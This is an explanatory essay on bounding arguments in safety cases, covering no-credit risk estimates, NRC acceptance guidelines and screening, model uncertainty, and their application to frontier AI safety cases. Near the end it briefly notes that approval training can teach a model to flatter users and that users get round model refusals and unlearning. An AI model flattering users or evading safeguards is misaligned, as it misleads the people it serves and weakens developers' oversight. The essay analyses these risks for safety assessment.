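# Bounding arguments in AI safety cases: judging risk without credit for mitigations, and the limits set by model uncertainty

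## Safety cases, mitigations and what it means to take credit

A bounding argument shows that a system is safe enough without relying on its protective measures. The analyst calculates the risk as if some or all of those measures did not work, then compares it with an acceptance threshold, the level of risk above which a regulator or owner will refuse the system. If this pessimistic estimate is below the threshold, the system can go ahead. Nuclear engineers have reasoned this way for decades, and AI developers now do something similar when they argue that a model could not cause severe harm even with its safeguards switched off. A bounding argument is usually part of a larger document, the safety case. The vocabulary of bounding arguments comes from probabilistic risk assessment, the branch of engineering that estimates how often accidents will happen by working through the combinations of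 failures that lead to them.

### What a safety case contains

Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, described a safety case as documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument that a system is adequately safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. Its top claim is a statement about the system, for instance that a boiler will not burst in normal operation. The evidence might be test results, design documents or years of operating records. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they want to establish. Test reports without an argument are therefore not a safety case, because nobody has explained why those tests are enough.

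Large claims in a safety case rest on smaller ones. Bishop and Bloomfield give the example of a plant that is safe provided at least two feed pumps are always available. The engineers can prove that the plant is safe under that assumption, separately calculate the chance that the assumption fails, and qualify the top claim accordingly, for example by claiming a 0.999 chance of safe operation in a given year.

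Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add two elements. The first is the objective, which sets how safe the system must be. In their illustrative sketch for a general-purpose AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The second is the scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. Their sketch covers the model as its developer releases it, plus an allowance for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around it. Once users get more out of the model than that allowance covers, the developer has to write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

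According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since been adopted in offshore energy, military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The practice spread partly because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had shaken confidence in the older approach, which required manufacturers to follow fixed design rules but not to show that the result was safe.

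Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do, and that critics worry about false assurance. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write their safety cases at the point of release and to argue mainly that tests found nothing wrong, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the start of design until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its designers made over years, and testing is one step among many.

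### Risk along a chain of events

A mitigation is anything that makes a harmful event rarer or less severe. A mitigation that surrounds an AI model, such as a filter on dangerous requests, is usually called a safeguard. Feakins and colleagues set out the standard order of work. Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of any hazard they cannot remove. Finally, someone with the authority to accept the residual risk decides whether to do so.

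To make that decision, they need a measure of risk. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) uses the common one, the frequency of harm multiplied by its severity. An accident usually needs something to start it and then one or more protections to fail, so the analyst calculates the frequency of harm by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each later failure, given everything that has already happened.

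Take an invented warehouse. On average it has 0.01 fires a year, or one a century, and its sprinkler fails to control a fire 1 time in 20. Then

0.01 fires a year × 0.05 = 0.0005 uncontrolled fires a year,

which is one every 2,000 years. If each uncontrolled fire destroys £10 million of goods, the expected loss is £5,000 a year.

This calculation *takes credit* for the sprinkler. Credit is the reduction in calculated risk that an analysis attributes to a mitigation. Here it reduces the expected number of uncontrolled fires from 0.01 to 0.0005 a year, a factor of 20. An analyst withholds the credit by changing the sprinkler's probability of failure from 0.05 to 1. The expected number of uncontrolled fires then goes back up to 0.01 a year, and the expected loss to £100,000. The sprinkler will probably still work, but the conclusion no longer depends on it.

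The result is a no-credit bound, an upper bound on risk that assumes the named mitigations always fail. Someone who reports a risk "without credit for mitigations" has to say which ones, because the choice can change the figure greatly. Suppose the warehouse also has a fire door that fails 1 time in 10. With credit for both the sprinkler and the door, fires get past them 0.00005 times a year. Without credit for the sprinkler, the figure is 0.001, and without credit for either, it is 0.01, which is 200 times the first figure.

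Withholding credit is attractive because the probabilities in the middle of the chain are hard to establish. The 0.05 has to be the chance that the sprinkler fails *when there is a fire*, which a monthly test under normal conditions does not measure. Fires in this warehouse may be mostly electrical, for example, and the fault that ignites the stock may also cut power to the water pump. Multiplying the sprinkler's failure rate by the door's could also understate the risk, because one problem, such as a neglected maintenance contract, could disable both (a common-cause failure). An analyst who takes no credit for either protection does not need to settle these questions.

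### Best, conservative and bounding estimates

Analysts distinguish estimates by how deliberately pessimistic they are. A best estimate has no deliberate pessimism and uses the most realistic assumptions available. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) that the term properly applies to deterministic calculations, such as the pressure rise from a hydrogen burn, and that people sometimes misapply it to the mean or point values in a probabilistic assessment. Here, for convenience, the term has the looser meaning of any estimate made without deliberate bias.

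A conservative estimate is deliberately biased towards higher risk but is not guaranteed to cover the worst case. A bounding estimate is meant to be at least as high as the true risk under every credible assumption. The NRC treats bounding as the extreme end of conservative. In its example of human error, a conservative analyst assigns an operator's mistake a probability that the true value is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analyst sets the probability to 1.

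*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the NRC by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), uses a stricter definition. An analysis is bounding only if it bounds both how bad the outcome is and how likely it is. If it bounds only one of them, it is merely conservative. Suppose, in the warehouse example, that 0.03 fires a year is the highest frequency any competent fire engineer would defend, and that the analyst counts every uncontrolled fire as a total loss.

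| Fires a year | Sprinkler fails | Uncontrolled fires a year | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (realistic) | 1 time in 20 (realistic) | 0.0005 | best |
| 0.01 (realistic) | 1 time in 5 (pessimistic) | 0.002 | conservative |
| 0.01 (realistic) | always | 0.01 | conservative, although it takes no credit for the sprinkler |
| 0.03 (highest credible) | always | 0.03 | bounding |

A calculation without credit is therefore a bounding estimate only if its other inputs are not too optimistic. In the sprinkler example, it leaves out any benefit from the sprinkler, but the result still depends on the starting frequency of fires. The 0.01 in the third row bounds the true risk only if fires are no more frequent than that.

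These definitions depend heavily on the word "credible". Drouin and colleagues call an outcome credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis, which leaves room for argument about who the experts are. An analyst also can't fix a percentile in advance. A bounding value might sit at the 95th or 98th percentile of a full analysis, but the analyst would have to do that analysis to find out, and the bounding calculation was meant to avoid it. If an analyst does have a distribution for one input and takes its 95th percentile, the decision makers choose whether to call that value bounding or conservative.

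Withholding credit and removing conservatism are easy to confuse, because in both the analyst changes an assumption about how well things work. Withholding credit raises the calculated risk, while removing conservatism lowers it. In the warehouse, withholding credit for the sprinkler raises the figure from 0.0005 to 0.01. An analyst who starts at 0.03, studies the fire records and concludes that 0.01 is realistic has removed conservatism while still taking no credit for the sprinkler. Crediting the sprinkler would remove more conservatism and lower the figure to 0.0005.

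Drouin and colleagues describe a routine in which the analyst starts with a crude bounding figure and, if it is too high to pass, replaces pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones, generally going no further than necessary to get below the criterion. This is a legitimate way to save effort, but it means that two figures just under the same threshold can rest on very different assumptions. One may be calculated as if every protection fails, while the other may have passed only after most of its pessimistic assumptions were replaced. Heavily conservative assumptions also exaggerate some contributors to risk and hide others, so a bounding analysis is a poor guide to what most needs fixing.

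### Chance, and three ways of not knowing

Someone who knew that the warehouse averaged 0.01 fires a year still could not say whether one would start next year. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and study cannot reduce it. All other uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so better information can reduce it. Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds.

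*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the values of the quantities in a risk model, when the analyst takes the model itself to be right. The sprinkler's failure rate of 1 in 20 might come from 2 failures in 40 trials, in which case the true rate could easily be 1 in 10 or 1 in 50. Methods for handling this are mature. The analyst gives each quantity a probability distribution and uses these to calculate a distribution for the result.

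*Model uncertainty* means not knowing which of several defensible models is right, when the choice changes the answer. Suppose fire engineers disagree about whether one sprinkler head can control a fire in tall racks or whether two must open. If each head fails 1 time in 20, independently, then needing both nearly doubles the chance of failure, to about 1 in 10. More trials of a single head would not resolve the disagreement. In practice, analysts pick one model and check how much the result changes under the others. They can also weight the models and combine them, but Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical.

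*Completeness uncertainty* is uncertainty about what the model leaves out. For example, the fire frequency for the warehouse may date from before the owner began charging battery-powered forklifts there overnight. A bounding calculation can cover the forklifts only if the analyst knows about them. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave unknown omissions to other defences, such as safety margins and monitoring after the change.

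The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp, since a small change in a model can look just like a change in a parameter, but the categories show which uncertainties withholding credit removes. Setting the sprinkler's failure probability to 1 removes the 2-in-40 problem and the disagreement about one head or two. The uncertainty about the forklifts remains, and if they make fires five times as common as the analyst believes, the no-credit figure is five times too low.

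### Systems with no specification to read

For conventional equipment, engineers reduce completeness uncertainty by working from a written description of what each part should do. Rushby breaks the assurance of a computer system into four claims: the requirements capture what the customer wants, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification meets the requirements, and the finished system meets the specification. An analyst can take each function in the specification and ask what happens if it stops, acts late or gives a wrong value. The answers form an initial list of failure modes.

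A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, and no document specifies how it should work. The developers of a camera system for a self-driving car, for example, have a requirement (find the pedestrians) and many labelled images, but no written account of how the system should get from the pixels to the pedestrian. They can inspect the trained network's weights, but they can't tell from these what the network ought to do, so an analyst has no list of intended functions to go through. Rushby calls the operation of such vision systems opaque and unsuited to conventional assurance, and notes that a small alteration to an image can make a system misclassify it. Writing in 2017, he expected rapid change because formal verification of neural networks had already had some success. Nine years later, Feakins and colleagues still expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose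 networks.

The missing specification also makes it harder to take credit for careful development, which is a mitigation because it makes failures rarer. Early nuclear regulators, as Rushby reads them, gave no credit for it. They seemed to presume that protection software contained faults, and required enough random testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Had they accepted 90 per cent confidence that the software was free of faults, it would have been enough for tests to show that it would fail less than once in 100 demands if it did have faults, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But that confidence has to come from the four claims, and for a learned system two of them refer to a specification that does not exist. The remaining evidence is mainly testing, and a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that even for ordinary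 software, a change in its inputs can radically alter how often it fails.

If nobody can say how often a learned system fails, the analyst can withhold credit for it by assuming that it always fails, then check whether the risk is still tolerable. How much this helps depends on where the system sits in the chain of events. If it does the sprinkler's job, setting its failure probability to 1 removes it from the calculation. But if it can start fires, it contributes to the 0.01, and the analyst still needs to know what it might do. This leaves the question of when a figure calculated without credit justifies accepting a system or a change to one.

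## How nuclear regulators use bounding analyses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes figures for how much extra risk it will accept from a change to a licensed reactor. They appear in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which engineers usually cite as Regulatory Guide 1.174. A company uses the guide when it wants to change something its licence depends on, such as how often it tests a group of valves. The company may use another method, but it must always justify its analysis.

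### The acceptance guidelines

The NRC judges a change by two frequencies, both measured per reactor-year (one reactor for one year). Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that damage the reactor core. Large early release frequency covers only those accidents in which radioactive material escapes before evacuation or other emergency measures take effect, so that people nearby could suffer early health effects. The company calculates how much the change would raise each frequency.

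| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| none (a clear decrease) | none (a clear decrease) | the change meets the risk requirement |
| below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁷ | very small: considered without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | considered only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release |
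| above 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁶ | not normally considered |

A change has to satisfy both sets of figures. Even if the increase is very small, the discussion shifts to lowering the plant's total core damage frequency when there are signs that it is well above 10⁻⁴.

The NRC deliberately treats the boundaries as approximate and compares mean values with them. It expects more detail the closer a result comes to a boundary. When the result is very small compared with the guideline, "a simple bounding analysis may suffice", and the company can skip the detailed uncertainty analysis.

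Suppose a company wants to service a backup pump less often, and nobody can say how much less reliable the pump will become. The pump matters only after a certain kind of pipe break, which happens at most once in 1,000 years. Core damage then follows only if a separate cooling system fails as well, which it does at most once in 10,000 demands, even when the pump has already failed. The analyst assumes that the pump never works:

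10⁻³ breaks a year × 1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents a year.

The new schedule can add at most 10⁻⁷ a year to the risk from this kind of accident, whatever it does to the pump. That is a tenth of the "very small" limit. The analyst has to count the whole 10⁻⁷ as the increase, because the no-credit figure is the same before and after the change, and subtracting one from the other would give zero and could hide a real rise in risk. If the separate system failed once in 100 demands, the bound would be 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit, and the company would have to find out how reliable the pump is.

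The NRC expects each decision to take account of the cumulative effect of earlier changes, because twenty changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would together add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the highest line in the table. Whatever the calculated risk, the NRC also requires the change to comply with existing regulations, unless the company is seeking an exemption, and to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection. The company must also monitor what happens afterwards.

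### Screening out what the risk model omits

The guidelines assume a risk model that covers every hazard and every operating state, but many models leave some out, such as earthquakes or periods when the reactor is shut down. NUREG-1855, the guidance by Drouin and colleagues, explains how a company can show that a missing piece would not affect the decision, a process analysts call screening.

Analysts start with qualitative screening, which needs no risk figure. They can leave out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert, and they can leave out shutdown risk when a rule change affects only the risk at full power. They can also drop a hazard that neither forces the reactor to shut down nor harms the equipment needed to deal with an accident. Drouin and colleagues rule out two shortcuts. An analyst can't dismiss a hazard merely because the plant's design meets the regulator's standard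 review plan, since the core damage frequency might still be too high when properly calculated. Nor can an analyst dismiss an accident by assuming that operators would recover from it, because that takes credit for the operators without calculating how often they fail.

Whatever remains goes to quantitative screening, where the analyst moves from a bounding estimate to a conservative and then a realistic one only until the item falls below a criterion. For events that could start an accident, the criteria include these:

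- The event happens less than once in 100 million years (10⁻⁸ a year).
- It happens less than 10⁻⁷ times a year and less than 1 per cent as often as core damage from the plant's internal events, and it would not breach or bypass the containment or lead directly to core damage.
- It happens less than 10⁻⁶ times a year and less than 10 per cent as often as core damage from internal events, and core damage would also require at least two trains of safety equipment to fail independently of it.

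The last of these criteria does give credit for protective equipment, but as a count of systems rather than a failure probability. The systems must be independent, so the analyst can't use this criterion if the event itself can disable both trains.

An analyst could get around a limit on individual accident sequences by splitting a large risk into small ones. Suppose one sequence makes up 8 per cent of the core damage frequency from fires. If it were split into sixteen variants of half a per cent each, all of them would fall below a 1 per cent limit and be discarded. To prevent this, Drouin and colleagues also require everything discarded to total less than 5 per cent, and this cumulative limit takes precedence over the individual one.

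The distinction between conservative and bounding estimates matters because discarding an event takes less analysis than estimating its risk. An analyst can discard an explosion by bounding its force and showing that even the strongest credible blast would not damage the plant, regardless of how often explosions happen. If the blast could do damage, the analyst must also bound its frequency. An analyst who is conservative about only the severity or only the frequency must be at least realistic about the other, since an optimistic value could cancel some of the pessimism.

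A bounding estimate must also cover the full range of possibilities. If a model leaves out accidents caused by broken pipes, and the analyst considers only breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide, the estimate is not bounding because a smaller or larger break might be worse. The frequency must be the total for all the breaks the model omits. The assumptions must still hold under the proposed change. An analyst may have excluded tornadoes from the analysis because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reasoning fails if the change involves moving a barrier.

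If a company cannot screen out an item missing from its risk model, it can narrow its proposal so that it no longer affects that item. Otherwise it must add the item to the model, provided the NRC has endorsed a standard for doing so. If there is no such standard, the company can submit its bounding or conservative estimate as evidence, so crude estimates matter most for hazards that lack an agreed modelling method.

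### Disagreement about the model

The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) illustrates model uncertainty with two computer programs, MELCOR and MAAP, that simulate how a reactor core melts. They model some processes differently, such as how far solid debris can block the flow of material through the vessel, and can predict different temperatures and amounts of hydrogen. Both match the available experiments well, but there is little data to settle their differences.

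Regulators handle many such choices by accepting a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review, and is widely adopted by the relevant technical community. One example is the assumption that a standby component has the same chance of failing each time it is needed. The NRC has accepted consensus models in the applications they were proposed for, so companies don't each have to defend the same choice. But wide adoption does not show that a model is right, and Drouin and colleagues caution that even the standard statistical models for equipment failure may not suit every situation.

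Where no consensus exists, the company does a sensitivity study, recalculating the risk with an alternative model to see whether the change still falls in the same row of the table. The alternative has to be reasonable, meaning that the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original model's. The NRC asks companies to look for alternatives that would push the result towards rejection, though the search need not be exhaustive. If a company finds one, it can use the finding to decide where it needs extra safeguards or closer monitoring. For some questions, notably how often earthquakes of a given strength occur, analysts do weight the models and combine them. The weights are subjective, so the NRC still wants to know how much the answer depends on them.

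When an analysis gives no credit for the backup pump, its result no longer depends on how pumps wear out, but it still depends on how the separate cooling system is modeled. Suppose one defensible model shows that this system cannot cool the core by itself after this kind of break. Core damage would then follow every time the pump failed, and the no-credit figure would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ a year. Modeling errors of this kind can be much larger than errors in failure rates. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* cites earlier case studies of how much pumping capacity a plant needs, in which model uncertainty was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty.

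A sensitivity study needs a rival model to replace the first, and sometimes engineers don't know enough to write one. Drouin and colleagues give the example of digital instrumentation and control, the computer-based equipment that reads a plant's sensors and operates its machinery. They say people do not fully understand how this equipment can fail. An analyst can compare two estimates of how often such a system stops working, but neither covers a failure that nobody has thought of. Engineers who propose AI components for nuclear plants face the same difficulty.

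### Omissions that nobody has noticed

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, long exposure to concentrated boric acid severely corroded the head of the reactor vessel. The NRC uses the case to illustrate completeness uncertainty. It adds that engineers who knew about a boric acid leak have sometimes still badly underestimated the corrosion, because they made wrong assumptions about the leak or the conditions around it. A bound on vessel failure calculated from those underestimates would have been too low, however pessimistic its other inputs.

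For failures that nobody has foreseen, the NRC relies first on defence in depth, a series of protections that do not all depend on the same analysis. A plant should withstand hazards without an accident starting, prevent core damage if one does start, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect the public from any that escapes, for example by evacuation. A company making a change cannot sacrifice one of these layers just because the calculated risk is low. It must also check whether the change introduces a new common cause of failure or makes the plant rely too heavily on procedures in place of equipment. Safety margins add protection because a component built to withstand more than the expected load may survive if the analyst underestimated that load.

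Monitoring can then reveal mistakes, if they affect something the staff can measure. The company tracks how the affected equipment performs, investigates failures and corrects their causes. When the analysis is uncertain, it introduces a widespread change in stages. No plant runs long enough to show whether its core damage frequency rose by one in a million a year, so staff watch substitutes such as battery voltage or how often a generator starts when needed. The NRC wants assurance that these measures reflect the possible increase in risk and would show deterioration long before it endangered the public.

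The NRC also set its thresholds to allow only small increases in risk, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It acknowledges that it could in theory have let companies remove any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than its benefits justified.

### The cost of stacked conservatism

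Nuclear operators complain that cautious assumptions compound. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by representatives of British nuclear operators, gives the example of a radiation dose that depends on three quantities, including the amount of radioactive material present and the fraction that escapes. If the analyst sets each quantity at ten times its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

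How much the stacked figure of 1,000 times the median dose overstates the risk depends on whether the three quantities vary together. Suppose each follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, with a 95th percentile ten times its median. If the quantities are independent, they are unlikely to all be extreme at once, and the 95th percentile of their product is 10^√3, or about 54, times the median dose. The stacked figure is then nearly twenty times too high. But if one shared cause drives all three up together, the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the median. An analyst who calls the stacked figure absurd is therefore assuming that the quantities are at least partly independent.

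The Safety Case Forum recommends using cautious values, around the 95th percentile, for about two quantities and the mean for the rest. In the independent example, this gives a result roughly 270 times the median, still about five times the true 95th percentile. The forum also describes an operator that routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. A review found that the supposed best estimate contained so many cautious assumptions that it was conservative enough by itself.

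Such errors can lead to wasted work or harm. The forum reports that engineers at one site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock. Unnecessary protective equipment also needs inspection and repair, and the workers who maintain it may receive more radiation than it prevents others from receiving.

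Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, tried to measure the effect for fires at three US nuclear plants. They started from the official method, whose rules they say are agreed to be bounding, and replaced its cautious assumptions one at a time. The table shows the resulting change in core damage frequency from fires.

| Assumption replaced | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
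|---|---|---|---|
| heat from burning electrical cabinets | −69% | −72% | −34% |
| one treatment for all types of electrical cabinet | −65% | −8% | −12% |
| continued fire growth despite firefighting | −64% | −1% | −4% |
| chance and duration of false signals from damaged circuits | −41% | −22% | −30% |
| how often fires start | −21% | −25% | −21% |

Assuming that fires would not grow cut the figure by 64 per cent at one plant and by 1 per cent at another, so no single discount could correct for the conservatism. The percentages show how much the figure depends on each assumption, not how far the official method was wrong. For the reductions in the top row, for example, Saunders and Burns assumed that cabinet fires would be too small to damage nearby cables, while the tests that might support this were still under way. Both worked for an engineering consultancy that had devised the alternative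 treatment of cabinets, and the NRC had declined to endorse that treatment.

Their account also gives an example of the opposite error, in which a method with a reputation for being bounding gave credit that the evidence did not justify. The official method allowed analysts to halve the chance of certain circuit failures if the circuit had its own power transformer. Later tests by the NRC and an industry research institute did not support the halving, and the NRC stopped accepting it.

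Conservatism can also put contributors to risk in the wrong order. El-Shanawany built a small illustrative model of a reactor emergency in which operators have to start a backup system. The usual cautious assumption gives them three hours, although 12 to 18 hours is the most likely range. With three hours, operator error was the largest contributor to failure, at about 50 per cent, ahead of a faulty valve at 45 per cent. With the full range of times, operator error fell to about 30 per cent and the valve rose to 62 per cent. A manager who relied on the cautious version might therefore have paid for more operator training without addressing the valve. The paper gives two inconsistent values for the revised chance of operator error. The higher one would put the operators' share at about 39 per cent, still below the valve's. The formula linking time to error is not based on research on human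 reliability, so the example shows only that such a reversal can happen.

Defenders of bounding reply that an estimate need only be accurate enough for the decision. The NRC says that a more detailed model is typically necessary only when a result is close to a boundary. The Safety Case Forum largely agrees, and recommends crude assumptions to save effort when the plant still meets its criteria easily. In its example, specialists could not prove that self-heating radioactive packages in a store would hold if the ventilation failed, so the safety analysts assumed a release. Several weeks later, they concluded that the store needed another fan with a separate electricity supply and its own generator. A fuller calculation of the heat then showed that no release could reasonably occur. If the consequences of a release had been low, the crude assumption would have done no harm and nobody would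 have needed the fuller calculation.

This is a good defence of bounding for a decision to accept or reject one change. It does not extend to ranking repairs, and it assumes that analysts look for errors in both directions. The forum advises them to search intensively for excessive caution when a calculated dose is just above a threshold, but to use a dose just below it unchanged if the calculation was demonstrably conservative. Analysts who search only when a result exceeds the threshold will tend to remove pessimistic errors and leave optimistic ones in place. The NRC's demand for alternatives that favour rejection counteracts this tendency. Keeping a record of each cautious assumption also helps because, as the forum warns, people sometimes cite the same one to answer a series of new problems until no conservatism remains.

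## The argument, premise by premise

A company that defends a change with a bounding argument claims that the change adds less risk than the threshold allows, even without credit for some named mitigation. The conclusion follows if five things are true:

1. The threshold is justified: a change that adds less risk than this is acceptable.
2. Withholding credit for a mitigation never lowers the calculated risk.
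3. Every remaining factor in the calculation is at or above its true value.
4. The list of scenarios omits nothing that matters.
5. The comparison of the old system with the new is itself conservative: the calculated increase is at least as large as the real one.

If withholding credit for mitigations only raises the calculated risk of the new system, the other factors are set high enough, and the list is complete, then the calculated risk is at least as high as the true risk. The premise about comparison is needed only when the threshold applies to an increase in risk rather than to total risk. If a premise fails, the change may still be safe, but the calculation no longer shows that it is.

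Whether the remaining factors are high enough is mainly a statistical question, because analysts must infer failure rates from a limited number of tests. The other four premises are harder to check by testing, and a calculation can violate any of them even if all its numbers are correct.

### The threshold

In older industries, the threshold is a published number with a unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, the operator must usually make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

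An operator whose bound falls between the two British figures therefore still has to show that reducing the risk further would be impracticable. A calculation without credit does not help show this, because it treats every excluded mitigation as having no effect. For the same reason, a no-credit figure below the threshold does not justify removing the mitigations, which may still reduce the risk greatly at little cost.

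Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, for example at helping with cyberattacks, at which the developer has to add certain safeguards or hold the model back. Their practical advantage is that a developer can test a model's abilities today, whereas nobody has records of how often an unprecedented catastrophe happens. But Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds often neglect circumstances outside the model, such as who might want to misuse it. If the number of people trying to misuse a model doubles, the risk doubles too, but the model's test score can stay the same.

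Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. A developer who argues only that an AI model is below a capability threshold still has to show how much harm a model just below the threshold could do.

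*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example in which an organisation accepts a new system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example does not explain what either number measures, so a reader cannot judge whether 0.25 is tolerable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers to leave a safety margin between the assessed risk and the threshold. The margin should allow for later improvements in the model's abilities, for evaluators failing to elicit its full abilities, and for users getting around safeguards. A calculation that gives a safeguard no credit already allows for users getting around it, but the developer still needs a margin for the other two. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave out the margin and tend to accept risks one at a time,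 without a rule for the total.

AI developers mostly set their own risk thresholds, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, decides how often a catastrophic aircraft failure is acceptable. A developer who controls both the risk estimate and the threshold can make the argument succeed by changing either.

### Mitigations that do harm

In the warehouse example, the no-credit figure was always at least as high as the credited one, because raising a probability of failure to 1 cannot lower a product of positive numbers. The bound holds only if the sprinkler does nothing except put out fires. Suppose its pipes burst once in 50 years and each flood ruins £6 million of stock, an expected loss of £120,000 a year. With the £5,000 from uncontrolled fires, the true expected loss is £125,000. An analyst who withholds credit by leaving the sprinkler out of the calculation gets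 £100,000, the expected loss from fires in a warehouse without a sprinkler, so the supposed upper bound is lower than the true figure.

The real warehouse does have a sprinkler, so the analyst should assume that it is installed, never puts out a fire and still bursts:

£100,000 + £120,000 = £220,000 a year.

A real sprinkler is unlikely to be this bad, but £220,000 is an upper bound however well it works, provided the flood estimate is high enough.

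Let F be the yearly loss if the mitigation never helps, p the probability that it fails when needed, and H the yearly harm it causes. The true loss is pF + H. Leaving the mitigation out gives F, which is too low exactly when the mitigation does more harm than good, that is, when H is greater than (1 − p)F, the loss it prevents. The sum F + H is never too low.

Many mitigations do harm less directly, by changing how people behave. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a buzzer that warns British train drivers when they have passed a signal at danger. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may come to cancel it by instinct and carry on. They offer this as an illustration and give no figures, but it shows a problem for a safety case, because the engineers assumed an attentive driver and the alarm itself can make drivers less attentive.

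Something similar could happen to a person who checks requests to an AI model for dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 1 dangerous request in 20. The developer then adds an automatic filter that lets through 1 dangerous request in 5. Because the reviewer now sees few dangerous requests and trusts the filter, he misses half of those that reach him.

| Calculation | Dangerous requests that get past both |
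|---|---|
| what really happens with the filter | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| no credit for the filter, reviewer as he was without it | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| no credit for the filter, reviewer as he is with it | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

The middle row gives half the true figure, even though it looks cautious. It leaves out the filter's benefit, but it also leaves out the complacency that the filter caused.

A mitigation can also encourage people to take more risk. Machine unlearning methods, for example, aim to remove harmful abilities from a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can bring back abilities that these methods suppress in most situations, and warn that fragile mitigations can give developers unjustified confidence in releasing a model. If a developer trusts the unlearning enough to give the model to ten times as many people, an analyst who gives the unlearning no credit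 must still count all of those people.

Some mitigations change the model in unwanted ways. Training a model on human approval can make its behaviour safer, but it can also teach the model to flatter users instead of telling them the truth. An evaluator might withhold credit for this training by testing an earlier version of the model that hasn't had it. The test would show how the model behaves without the training's benefits, but it could miss the flattery in the released version.

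The analyst avoids these errors by setting the mitigation's benefit to zero and giving every other factor the worst value it could have with the mitigation in place. This takes more work than deleting the mitigation from a diagram, because the analyst has to consider what else it does besides preventing accidents.

### The list of scenarios

A scenario missing from the analysis adds nothing to the calculated risk, however pessimistic the analyst is about the rest. If the threshold is 0.03 incidents a year and the no-credit bound is 0.02, the missing scenarios can add 0.01 before the argument fails. The actual margin may be larger, because the bound probably overstates the risk of the listed scenarios, but nobody knows by how much.

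Withholding credit for mitigations shortens the list an analyst needs. An analyst who gives credit for a model's refusals has to consider every way users might get round them, including ways nobody has tried yet. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the models of seven developers. An analyst who assumes that every attack succeeds needs to list only the harms that could follow and the routes to them that don't run through the safeguards.

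That list is still hard to complete. Traditional safety cases depend on engineers listing all the hazards before a system starts operating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* considers this infeasible for AI, because developers discover new abilities and risks only when they test a system under conditions like those of real use. The standard techniques also assume that engineers know what the system is meant to do and can look for deviations from its design, but a learned system has no comparable design. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers use words such as "no", "more" and "less" to ask what would happen if a pipe carried no coolant, or more than intended.

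Analysts can instead start from a harm and work backwards to its possible causes, but they first have to think of the harm. Published catalogues of AI risks help with this, although readers may mistake a long catalogue for a complete one. Databases of past incidents are biased towards events that attracted attention, since most rely on voluntary reports, and they cannot include kinds of accident that have not happened yet.

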